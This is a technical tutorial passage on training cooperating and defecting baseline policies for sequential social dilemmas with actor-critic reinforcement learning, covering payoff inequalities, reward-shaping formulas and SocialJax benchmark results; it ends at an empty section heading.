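# Training cooperative and defecting baseline policies with actor-critic methods

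## What baseline policies and actor-critic learning are

In research on games between learning agents, a baseline policy is a trained policy that stays fixed as a point of reference. A policy maps what an agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. Baseline policies usually come in pairs, one that reliably cooperates and one that reliably defects. Researchers use them in mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. They commonly train such a pair with actor-critic learning, a family of reinforcement learning methods, which improve a policy through trial, error and reward. The actor is the policy itself, and the critic estimates how much reward the policy will go on to collect.

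In the simplest games, baseline policies don't need training, because a cooperator can be one line of code that always plays "cooperate" and a defector one line that always plays "defect". Training becomes worthwhile when the game is a small simulated world, with apples to pick or a river to clean, where no single action amounts to cooperation and cooperating takes hundreds of sensible actions in a row.

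### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known social dilemma, meaning a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Four payoffs describe the game: R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; T, the temptation payoff for defecting on a cooperator; and S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. Every worked example that follows uses these values, given as the payoff to the row player:

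| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = -1 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, list five inequalities that define the game:

- $R > P$ (3 > 1): mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- $R > S$ (3 > -1): mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
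- $2R > T + S$ (6 > 4): mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- $T > R$ (5 > 3): defecting on a cooperator beats cooperating with one. The usual name for this motive is greed.
- $P > S$ (1 > -1): against a defector, defecting beats cooperating. This motive is fear.

With these payoffs, a player who switches from defection to cooperation loses 2 and the partner gains 4, whatever the partner does. Together the players earn 6 if both cooperate, 4 if only one does, and 2 if neither does.

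*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) uses a wider definition of a social dilemma, which keeps the first three inequalities and requires greed, fear or both. Chicken has greed without fear, because mutual defection is the worst outcome. Stag Hunt has only fear, because a player would rather cooperate with a cooperator and defects only out of worry that the partner will defect. The payoffs can also differ between players. For these asymmetric dilemmas, *Fairness over Equality* (2026) requires the inequalities to hold for each player separately.

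### Dilemmas that last many steps

A Markov game is a game over many steps in which the players' joint actions determine the rewards and the next state. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function for each player. Often each player sees only part of the state. The prisoner's dilemma above is a Markov game with a single state.

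To carry the inequalities over, one needs a payoff for a whole stretch of play. The standard choice is the expected discounted sum of rewards from a starting state $s$:

$$V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_{i,t}\right]$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is player $i$'s reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Pairing a cooperating policy and a defecting policy in all four combinations produces an empirical payoff matrix. Two cooperators each receive R, two defectors each receive P, and in a mixed pair the cooperator receives S and the defector T. If the matrix satisfies the dilemma inequalities for some starting state, the Markov game is a sequential social dilemma. Wang and colleagues use the stricter test, which requires both greed and fear, and call a game that passes it a sequential prisoner's dilemma.

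As a check on the definition, suppose the prisoner's dilemma repeats forever with $\gamma = 0.9$, one policy always cooperates and the other always defects. A constant reward $r$ then has a discounted sum of $r/(1-0.9) = 10r$, so the four payoffs become 30, 10, 50 and -10, and every inequality still holds.

The definition assumes that someone has already sorted the policies into cooperators and defectors, which is difficult because cooperation comes in degrees. Leibo and colleagues (2017) used a behavioural measure and two thresholds. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove the rival from the map for a while. Hitting someone earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. A policy's rate of beam use therefore measures its aggression. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperating,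 those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between belong to neither set.

### Where the practice came from

Leibo and colleagues (2017) obtained both cooperators and defectors by training selfish agents under different conditions. The agents used deep Q-learning, which has no separate actor. A neural network estimates the value of each action, and the agent mostly picks the one with the highest value. In Gathering, agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful or removal was brief. The researchers took policies from the peaceful conditions as cooperators and policies from the harsh conditions as defectors, then played them against each other to fill in the payoff matrix. Most of the Gathering settings that passed the dilemma test were prisoner's dilemmas. Their second game, a two-wolf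 hunt called Wolfpack, produced examples of Chicken and Stag Hunt as well.

A cooperator made this way is a selfish agent that had little to fight over during training. The method suited its original aim of studying how conflict emerges, but it is an awkward way to produce reference agents with a specified behavior. Wang and colleagues point out that it requires a thorough understanding of the environment and the ability to alter the game engine.

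The alternative is to keep the environment fixed and change the reward. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, deliberately trained one cooperative and one selfish policy and built a strategy that switches between them. Wang and colleagues did much the same a year later. They trained the pair, which they called "baseline policies", with actor-critic methods and blended the two into policies of intermediate cooperativeness. Lerer and Peysakhovich left the choice of learning algorithm open in principle, though they report trying A3C, an actor-critic method, in one follow-up experiment.

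### What a cooperator and a defector are good for

Both of those projects used the pair as parts of a conditional strategy, one that cooperates with cooperators and protects the agent from everyone else. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the classic example is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Copying makes no sense when the partner's last move was a long series of steps, such as a walk across half a map. Instead, an agent can keep two complete policies and choose between them, so it needs a competent defector as much as a competent cooperator.

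Baseline policies also serve as test opponents. In the test suite from *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), agents train in a game among themselves and then play with pre-trained bots they have never encountered. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody keeps the river clean, one test places three agents with four bots that clean almost all the time, so the sensible response is to eat the apples. Another test adds three bots that never clean to a group of four agents, which must then keep the river clean without the bots' help.

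Tests with the bots revealed a weakness that training scores had hidden. Some agents trained on the group's average reward did well among themselves in Stag Hunt but scored much closer to random play in the tests. They had practised only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. Group reward was still useful in Clean Up, where only the agents trained on it learned to do significantly better than random. These results are from 2021, but researchers still use the method. The experiments in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) place a learner beside teammates with pre-trained policies in games that include a prisoner's dilemma.

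The last use of baseline policies is to check that a game is a dilemma. With more than two players, the natural tool is a Schelling diagram, which plots an agent's payoff from cooperating and from defecting against the number of other agents who cooperate. In the two-player example here, the cooperator's line runs from -1 to 3 and the defector's from 1 to 5. The gap between the lines is fear at the left end, where the other player defects, and greed at the right end, where the other player cooperates. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of many-player dilemmas, uses these diagrams for its games.

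Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew them for *OpenSocialJax* without training any policies. They prompted each copy of a language model, GPT-6-Luna, to care either about the whole group or only about its own score. Teams of five played with every number of cooperators from zero to five. In the apple-harvesting game, defectors scored higher at every point, so greed and fear both held. In the river-cleaning game, only greed held. A lone cooperator among defectors scored higher than a defector in a team of defectors, because there are no apples without any cleaning. By the definitions above, that game is a social dilemma but not a prisoner's dilemma.

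A game can also fail the check outright. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested three Melting Pot games in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, and two passed. The third, Externality Mushrooms, looks like a dilemma from its rewards, since a red mushroom gives 1 to whoever eats it and a green one gives 2 split among all five players. Yet total reward peaked with one defector in the group instead of none, and agents generally got more reward with the cooperative policy. The explanation is that eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones gains later, when the others eat green ones too.

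Both sets of policies were trained on individual reward. The cooperators started alone and met additional players gradually, while the defectors started in the full five-player game and never learned that green mushrooms increase their own reward in the long run. The defectors were therefore selfish agents that had failed to learn what was in their own interest. The reward defines what an agent is trained to achieve, but whether the agent achieves it depends on the learning algorithm, especially on how well it connects current actions with rewards many steps later. In an actor-critic method, this connection depends largely on the critic.

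### How an actor-critic learner works

Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds the method up from its simplest ancestor, and the same route works here. Let $\pi(a|s)$ be the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\psi$ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The return is the discounted reward from step $t$ to the end of an episode of $H$ steps:

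$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{H-1} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

A policy gradient method adjusts $\psi$ in the direction that raises the expected return. The simplest version, called REINFORCE, plays out an episode and then makes this update for every action taken:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha \gamma^t G_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t|s_t)$$

The gradient term is the direction that makes the action just taken more probable. The return sets how far the update moves in that direction, or in the opposite direction if the return is negative. The learning rate $\alpha$ keeps the steps small.

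The problem with this update is noise, which appears even in one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the policy has one parameter, with the probability of defecting equal to $1/(1+e^{-\psi})$, and starts at $\psi = 0$, so it defects half the time. Its partner always cooperates. If the learner defects, the return is 5 and the gradient term is 0.5, so the update to $\psi$, before scaling by the learning rate, is +2.5. If it cooperates, the return is 3 and the gradient term is -0.5, so the update is -1.5. The average update is +0.5, towards defection, as expected for a selfish learner facing a cooperator. But half the updates move the policy towards cooperation, and every update differs from the average by 2.

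Now subtract 4, the average return, before multiplying. Defecting leaves 1, which gives a push of +0.5. Cooperating leaves -1, which also gives +0.5. Every single update now equals the average. The 4 is a variance baseline, a value that a learner subtracts from the return to reduce noise without changing the expected gradient. (It has nothing to do with baseline policies. The shared word is an accident.) The trick is safe for any quantity $b(s)$ that does not depend on the action, because its expected contribution vanishes:

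$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a|s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a|s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The subtraction gives an estimate of the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same situation. The advantage is $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and $V(s)$ is the expected return when the policy selects the action. In the example, defecting has an advantage of +1 and cooperating has an advantage of -1.

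A real learner does not know $V(s)$ and has to estimate it. That estimate, $\hat{V}$, is the critic. An actor-critic method uses it as the variance baseline and also in place of the rest of the episode, so that the learner can update after one step without waiting for the end. The quantity that drives both halves is the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \hat{V}(s') - \hat{V}(s)$$

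The first two terms are the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state $s'$. The last term is the critic's earlier estimate of their sum. If the critic is accurate, $\delta$ equals the advantage on average.

Suppose both players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma have just defected, so the reward is 1. The discount factor is 0.9, and the critic values the current state at 2 and the next at 1.5. Then

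$$\delta = 1 + 0.9 \times 1.5 - 2 = 0.35$$

The outcome was slightly better than the critic had predicted, so the actor makes defecting in that state a little more probable. With the one-parameter policy above and a learning rate of 0.1, the probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.504. The critic moves its estimate for the current state towards the new evidence, from 2 to 2.035 with the same learning rate. If the critic had valued the next state at 0.5, the error would have been -0.55, and the actor would have made defecting less probable after the same action and reward.

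This sensitivity is a drawback of the method. A poor estimate of the next state's value can push the actor in the wrong direction until the critic improves, whereas a poor variance baseline only adds noise, since its expected contribution is zero whatever its value. If two players settle into permanent mutual defection, the true value of their situation is 10, and the error disappears only when the critic's estimate reaches 10: $1 + 0.9 \times 10 - 10 = 0$.

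The update has no term for cooperation or defection. The learner facing a constant cooperator drifted towards defection because its reward was its own payoff. If it is trained on the sum of both players' payoffs instead, cooperating brings 6 and defecting brings 4, so the same update moves it towards cooperation.

In games where a player sees only part of the state, the history of its observations and actions replaces $s$. A recurrent neural network usually summarizes this history, carrying the summary from step to step. The rest of the update is unchanged.

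Work on baseline policies often uses three versions of the method, including A2C and A3C. A2C (advantage actor-critic) is essentially the procedure just described, with the temporal-difference error used in place of the advantage. A3C, the asynchronous version, runs many copies of the agent in parallel, each in its own copy of the game, and each agent updates a shared set of parameters without waiting for the others. Many of the Melting Pot bots of 2021 are A3C agents.

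Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) reuses each batch of experience for several updates but limits how much they can change the policy. Once the updates have shifted an action's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, from its value when the agent collected the data, shifting it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. Willis and colleagues trained their cooperators and defectors with PPO, and *SocialJax* includes several PPO variants among its benchmark learners.

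## Choosing the reward that makes an agent cooperate or defect

The actor-critic update favours neither cooperation nor defection, so the reward determines which one the agent learns. Rewarding an agent with only its own payoff is usually enough to train a defector. Researchers use several reward formulas to train cooperators. Some produce an agent that cooperates with anyone, while others produce one that cooperates only with cooperators.

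### A share of the other player's reward

The simplest formula adds a weighted copy of the partner's reward to the agent's own:

$$\tilde{r}_i = r_i + w\, r_j$$

The orientation weight $w$ sets how much the partner's reward counts relative to the agent's own. At 0 the agent is selfish, and at 1 it is utilitarian, maximising the players' total reward. Above 1, the partner's reward counts for more than the agent's own, and an agent trained on the partner's reward alone is a pure altruist. An agent with a negative weight is spiteful, because it gains when the partner loses. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) starts from a version with two weights that sum to 1, $\alpha$ on the agent's own reward and $1-\alpha$ on the other's. Apart from scale, this is the same objective with $w = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$. The attitude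 weights that Wang and colleagues used for their baseline policies also belong to this family.

In the running prisoner's dilemma, one can calculate the weight at which the agent switches from defection to cooperation. Let $p$ be the agent's probability of cooperating and $q$ the partner's. The agent's expected payoff is $1 - 2p + 4q$ and the partner's is $1 - 2q + 4p$. (Setting $p$ and $q$ to 0 or 1 recovers the four cells of the payoff table.) The agent therefore maximises

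$$J = (1 - 2p + 4q) + w\,(1 - 2q + 4p)$$

Suppose a single parameter $\phi$, a logit, sets the probability: $p = 1/(1+e^{-\phi})$. The slope of $p$ with respect to $\phi$ is $p(1-p)$, so

$$\frac{dJ}{d\phi} = p(1-p)(-2 + 4w)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is positive unless the policy is already certain, so the bracket determines the sign of the gradient. Cooperating reduces the agent's reward by 2 and adds $4w$ through the partner. The agent therefore learns to defect when $w$ is below 0.5 and to cooperate when it is above 0.5. At 0.5 the gradient is zero and only noise moves the policy. The gradient doesn't depend on the partner's behaviour $q$, so the result holds whether the partner cooperates, defects or is still learning.

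The weight also affects how fast the agent learns. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no noise, raising the probability of cooperation from 0.5 to 0.95 takes about 120 updates at weight 1 and about 620 at weight 0.6. A weight just above the switching point favors cooperation in principle, but the signal is so weak that a noisy learner may take very long to learn to cooperate.

Cooperating gives an agent more reward than defecting if $w > (T-R)/(R-S)$ when its partner cooperates, and if $w > (P-S)/(T-P)$ when its partner defects. Both fractions equal 2/4 here, but they can differ in other games. An agent that is meant to cooperate unconditionally then needs a $w$ above the larger fraction.

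### Common reward and reward exchange

With more players, the formula becomes $r_i + w\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$. Setting $w = 1$ gives every agent the group's total reward, which researchers call common reward or team reward.

Reward exchange is another way to write the same family. Willis and colleagues (2025) let each of $n$ agents keep a share $s$ of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others:

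$$r'_i = s\, r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Dividing by $s$ gives the weighted sum again, with $w = (1-s)/((n-1)s)$. The objectives are the same, but the rewards differ in size. In the running game, mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of 6 under the weighted sum with $w = 1$, but 3 under the equivalent exchange with $s = 1/2$, the same as a selfish agent receives. Exchange redistributes reward without creating any, so the critic's targets are similar in size at every setting. This makes exchange more convenient for comparing several weights.

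The exchange formula also gives a measure of how hard a dilemma is. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines the self-interest level $s^*$ as the largest share of their own reward that agents can keep while cooperation is still the best choice whatever the others do. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs R, P, T and S are 3, 1, 4 and 0. Defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and cooperating raises the other player's by 3, so the self-interest level is 3/4. In the running game, cooperation is the better choice if $-2s + 4(1-s) > 0$, so $s^* = 2/3$, which corresponds to the weight of 0.5 found above.

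The self-interest level $s^*$ tends to fall as players join, which can make a game look harder than it is. In a three-player version of the same dilemma, where each cooperator gives 1.5 to each of the two others, $s^*$ drops to 3/5 because each agent divides its reward among more co-players. The weight $w$ on each co-player's reward is 1/3 in both games, so $w$ is better for comparing games of different sizes.

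### A selfish defector and a spiteful one

Weights of 0 and -1 both lead to constant defection in the running game. The gradient is three times as large with the spiteful weight of -1, because the bracket $-2+4w$ equals -6 instead of -2. Using -1 therefore looks like an easy way to speed up training.

Selfish and spiteful agents behave differently in larger games. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gave agents a beam that subtracts 1 from its user's reward and 50 from its target's. A selfish agent gains nothing directly from firing it. A spiteful agent gains $-1 + 50|w|$ from each hit, so any weight below -0.02 makes hitting others directly rewarding. Such an agent might spend the episode attacking others instead of demonstrating free-riding. A reference defector should therefore have a weight of 0, unless the purpose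 is to test against a hostile opponent.

### Rewards that depend on how payoffs are divided

A weighted sum ignores who gets what, as long as the weighted total is the same. Other formulas reward particular divisions.

Social value orientation, or SVO, is a term from social psychology for a person's preferences about how to divide rewards between self and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a target angle. The observed angle compares the others' average reward $\bar{r}_{-i}$ with the agent's own, and the agent pays a penalty for missing its target $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$:

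$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{r}_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad U_i = r_i - k\,\left|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta\right|$$

$k$ is the strength of the penalty. McKee and colleagues call a target of 0° individualistic, 45° prosocial and 90° altruistic. A 45° target penalizes inequality, although the name "prosocial" suggests maximizing total reward. Mutual cooperation (3 each) and mutual defection (1 each) both have an angle of 45°, so neither incurs a penalty. With angles in radians, an agent with this target will not exploit a cooperator if $k$ exceeds about 2, but no value of $k$ makes it cooperate with a defector, since that produces inequality as well as a loss. A 90° target with $k$ above about 3.4 makes cooperation the better choice against both cooperators and defectors.

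An agent with a 0° target receives a penalty whenever the others' average reward is positive, which gives it a slight incentive to reduce their reward. Training a defector on its individual reward alone is safer. Negative payoffs require the two-argument arctangent found in most programming languages. For an exploited cooperator who earns -1 while the partner earns 5, it gives the intended 101°, whereas the ordinary arctangent gives -79°. If nobody earns anything, the angle is undefined and the programmer has to choose a convention.

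Inequity aversion penalises differences directly. Hughes and colleagues took the formula from behavioural economics:

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i\,\text{behind}_i - \beta_i\,\text{ahead}_i$$

The term $\text{behind}_i$ is the average, over all other players, of the amount by which each out-earns the agent, counting 0 for anyone who doesn't. $\text{ahead}_i$ is the same average for the amounts by which the agent out-earns them. The first penalty is a rough model of envy and the second of guilt. In the running game, equal outcomes keep their payoffs, the temptation payoff becomes $5 - 6\beta$ and the sucker's payoff becomes $-1 - 6\alpha$. A guilt weight $\beta$ above 1/3 removes greed, but neither penalty removes fear, and envy makes it worse, so the game becomes a Stag Hunt. With $\beta = 0.5$ and no envy, cooperating earns more than defecting only if the partner cooperates more than two thirds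 of the time.

Proportional fairness replaces rewards with their logarithms, so that a given gain counts for more when it goes to somebody who has little. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, train agent $i$ to maximise

$$\log V_i + \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \log V_j$$

where $V_j$ is the expected discounted return of agent $j$. Their $\alpha$ is an orientation weight applied to logarithms. For a two-player dilemma with greed, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by switching alone, once $\alpha$ reaches

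$$\frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}$$

This requires positive payoffs, and the running example has S = -1. Adding a large enough constant to every payoff fixes this but also changes the threshold, which is 0.21 after adding 2 and 0.39 after adding 10. The dilemma is the same in both cases, so a fairness weight means little unless we also know where zero lies on the payoff scale.

The table shows how these formulas change the row player's payoffs in the running game. In the column headings, the player's own move comes first.

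| Training reward | C, C | C, D | D, C | D, D | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward, $w = 0$ | 3 | -1 | 5 | 1 | Defect | Defect |
| Spiteful, $w = -1$ | 0 | -6 | 6 | 0 | Defect | Defect |
| Common reward, $w = 1$ | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Partner's reward only | 3 | 5 | -1 | 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Guilt, $\beta = 0.5$ | 3 | -1 | 2 | 1 | Cooperate | Defect |
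| SVO 45°, $k = 3$ | 3 | -3.95 | 2.05 | 1 | Cooperate | Defect |
| SVO 90°, $k = 4$ | -0.14 | -1.79 | -2.07 | -2.14 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Sum of logs, payoffs raised by 2 | 3.22 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 2.20 | Cooperate | Defect |

The guilt, 45° and sum-of-logs rewards produce conditional cooperators. This may be desirable in an agent that has to do well among unfamiliar agents, but it is a drawback in a baseline policy that should cooperate reliably.

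These distribution-sensitive rewards also need extra machinery in games that last many steps. A weighted sum can be applied at every step, because the weighted rewards add up to the weighted returns. Inequity doesn't add up in this way. If two agents eat one apple each at different moments, a step-by-step comparison finds inequality twice, although the final result is equal. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards, which decay gradually after each apple:

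$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

With $\gamma\lambda = 0.9$, an apple counts for 0.35 ten steps later. McKee and colleagues smooth rewards in a similar way. Wei and colleagues combine altruism and fairness in one formula, which they apply to whole discounted returns instead of smoothed rewards. They treat positive and negative returns separately because the formula involves powers.

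Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by taking logarithms of long-run values. Their policy gradient uses a "fair advantage", which divides each agent's advantage by that agent's value at the start of the episode:

$$A_i^F = \sum_{j} c_i(j)\,\frac{A_j(s, \vec{a})}{V_j(s_0)}$$

The coefficient $c_i(j)$ is 1 for the agent itself and $\alpha$ for everyone else. If one agent expects a return of 30 and another expects 10, an extra unit for the poorer agent counts three times as much as one for the richer agent, before the coefficients apply. The researchers used this advantage in A2C and in a multi-agent version of PPO to get the two algorithms they tested, Fair MAA2C and Fair MAPPO. They acknowledge that the theory behind PPO's update does not cover Fair MAPPO, and that they have no proof that either algorithm converges.

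### How cooperation changes with the weight

*SocialJax*, the suite of dilemmas mentioned earlier, can be used to compare these formulas across nine games. It is written in JAX, a library that runs thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics processor, which makes it practical to test many rewards. Its simplest game is useful for checking the switching point.

In Coins, two players each have a colour. Picking up any coin earns 1, but if the coin has the partner's colour, the partner loses 2. Taking a coin of the partner's colour is therefore worth $1 - 2w$ to an agent with orientation weight $w$, so the switching point is again 0.5. It may be lower in practice, because the partner might have collected the coin anyway. In that case the partner also misses out on 1, which raises the total harm to 3 and lowers the switching point to 1/3.

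The measured returns fit this fairly well. *SocialJax* reports the following mean returns, with standard deviations, for PPO agents with reward exchange. The ratio in the column headings is $w$.

| Game | 0 (individual) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (common) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 ± 5 | 93 ± 1 | 162 ± 0 | 163 ± 0 | 164 ± 0 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 ± 0 | 70 ± 1 | 283 ± 42 | 393 ± 21 | 420 ± 35 |
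| Harvest: Closed | 71 ± 1 | 191 ± 18 | 311 ± 30 | 323 ± 18 | 338 ± 29 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 ± 0 | 136 ± 27 | 292 ± 17 | 328 ± 14 | 342 ± 17 |
| Clean Up | 0 ± 0 | 1260 ± 87 | 1780 ± 340 | 1310 ± 410 | 970 ± 90 |
| Coop Mining | 446 ± 49 | 727 ± 9 | 741 ± 7 | 729 ± 17 | 726 ± 9 |
| Mushrooms | 232 ± 5 | 342 ± 65 | 415 ± 11 | 410 ± 11 | 398 ± 1 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 ± 0 | 184 ± 27 | 299 ± 25 | 342 ± 65 | 505 ± 18 |
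| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 ± 40 | 233 ± 48 | 260 ± 23 | 226 ± 12 | 227 ± 17 |

Selfish agents in Coins earn little because taking one coin of each colour adds nothing to the total. The agent gains 1 from each coin, and its partner loses 2. With a weight of 0.5 on the partner's reward, the partner's coins are worth 0 to the agent by the simplest calculation, yet the return is almost at its maximum because walking to a worthless coin takes time the agent could spend reaching one worth 1. The improvement at 0.25 probably has the same cause. A partner's coin is then worth 0.5, so the agent still picks it up when it is close but otherwise prefers its own colour. Because the distance to each coin matters, behaviour changes gradually with the weight instead of switching sharply as it does in a matrix game.

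The other games differ in what cooperation requires. In the three Harvest games, apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Two of these games, Closed and Partnership, put the apples in rooms that agents can defend. In Coop Mining, iron ore gives a lone miner a reward of 1, while gold gives 8 to each of several miners who dig together. Gift Refinement triples the value of tokens that an agent gives away, so an agent has to trust others to give something back. It is the only game where every reduction in reward sharing is clearly harmful. Cooperation in Coop Mining needs only a little reward sharing, because mining gold already rewards each participant well.

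The game Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena uses the same payoffs as the running example. Agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, then zap one another, and the mix of tokens each one holds determines the payoffs. The return already matches the common-reward level at a ratio of 0.25, below the calculated switching point of 0.5. This needn't contradict the calculation, because a higher return in this game doesn't prove that agents cooperate more. Every cell of the payoff matrix has a positive total, so the group earns more whenever agents meet more often, even if they defect.

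The sweep over SVO angles gave these returns, rounded to whole numbers:

| Game | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 | 60 | 160 | 162 | 162 |
| Harvest: Open | 80 | 69 | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| Harvest: Closed | 81 | 75 | 75 | 299 | 310 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 77 | 72 | 72 | 226 | 234 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1060 | 1411 |
| Coop Mining | 210 | 208 | 416 | 630 | 648 |
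| Mushrooms | 6 | 51 | 292 | 321 | 401 |
| Gift Refinement | 104 | 105 | 105 | 107 | 228 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 23 | 23 | 24 | 35 | 53 |

At 45° the Harvest agents do no better than at 0°, and the Clean Up agents barely produce any apples. This is because the formula favors equal shares, and shares can be equal even when there are few apples. McKee and colleagues had found the same pattern in their own versions of the two games. In their Cleanup game, populations with a 45° target had an average collective return of 1, compared with 564 at 90°.

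The 0° column also supports the warning about spite. Agents with that target earned 12 in Coins and 6 in Mushrooms, while agents on plain individual reward earned 39 and 232. The two sets of runs may differ in other settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target. The sweep is also biased toward 90°, because the researchers chose the penalty strength that worked best there and kept it for the other angles, which might have done better with a different strength.

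More altruism did not always increase reward. In Harvest: Open, agents with an SVO angle of 90° earned 255, while common-reward agents earned 420. *SocialJax* notes that SVO can make agents leave apples for others to pick, sometimes so much that apples go uneaten.

### Why Clean Up does better with half a share

In Clean Up, agents scored 1780 when they shared half their reward and 970 when they shared all of it. In theory, a common reward removes the dilemma completely because every agent then has the same goal, but learning how to achieve that goal is difficult.

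*SocialJax* attributes the result to credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions earned a reward. Seven agents play Clean Up, and under common reward each one receives the same signal whenever anyone eats an apple, regardless of what it was doing. If the seven individual rewards vary independently and by the same amount, the variance of $r_i + w\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$ is proportional to $1 + 6w^2$. The agent's own reward accounts for 14% of that variance at weight 1, 40% at weight 0.5 and 73% at weight 0.25. The rest is noise when the agent is learning to pick apples. But the weight can't be zero, because an agent that cleans the river gets most of its reward through the apples that others eat.

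Common reward also weakens the incentive to act. If a co-player would have eaten an apple anyway, an agent that eats it first adds nothing to the total, whereas at weight 0.5 it still gains half an apple. An agent trained on common reward can therefore settle into doing very little while the others' work keeps its reward high, which is known as the lazy agent problem. Unlike an ordinary free-rider, a lazy agent has no conflict of interest with the group. Helping would increase its own training reward, but the signal is too weak or too noisy for it to learn this.

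Willis and colleagues (2025) found a similar best weight for Clean Up. They first trained agents selfishly, then lowered the share $s$ in steps and looked for the largest $s$ whose total reward was not significantly below the best. They estimated it at between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up, equivalent to a weight between 0.4 and 0.5, and between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest, equivalent to a weight between 1/3 and 0.4. Lowering $s$ further made little difference in their Clean Up runs. The mean total reward was 4613 at 0.25 and 4313 at 0.18, with standard deviations of 439 and 504. Their agents had learned to clean and harvest before sharing began, which may be why a noisier reward lowered total reward less. If so, the near-doubling in *SocialJax* reflects the difficulty of learning Clean Up from scratch as much as the game's incentives.

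Xu and colleagues found an even larger gap in Clean Up. Under a utilitarian objective, only two of seven agents learned to harvest, and the group ate about 40 apples per episode. With proportional fairness, the group ate about 120, and all seven agents got a similar number. But the runs lasted only 300,000 steps, compared with 300 million in the *SocialJax* settings for the same game, so the utilitarian agents might have caught up with more training. When the researchers varied $\alpha$ in Fair MAPPO, full sharing again did worst and $\alpha = 0.7$ did best, so partial sharing seems to help even when the objective is fairness.

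Pure altruism creates a different division of labour, because some agents must eat the apples even if all of them are trained to favour others. The altruistic populations that McKee and colleagues trained had high collective returns, but a few agents collected most of the reward. On a scale where 1 means equal shares, they scored 0.29 in HarvestPatch and 0.41 in Cleanup. An agent from such a population may mostly clean or mostly eat, and only one that cleans would do as a reference cooperator. In Cleanup, mixed populations with an average target of 75° had both a higher return (1939) and a higher equality score (0.87).

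*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes lazy agents as a persistent problem in teams of language models as well as in classical multi-agent learning. But common reward can work when agents start out capable. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organisations of up to nine language-model agents on one collective advantage, without estimating any individual's contribution. Their average score on 16 held-out benchmarks, across the organisation sizes tested, rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. These agents began with a capable language model and all shared the same weights, so they did not have to discover basic skills through the team's reward. Clean Up agents that start from random behaviour are worse placed because they do have to learn those skills that way.

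### Setting the scale and the weight

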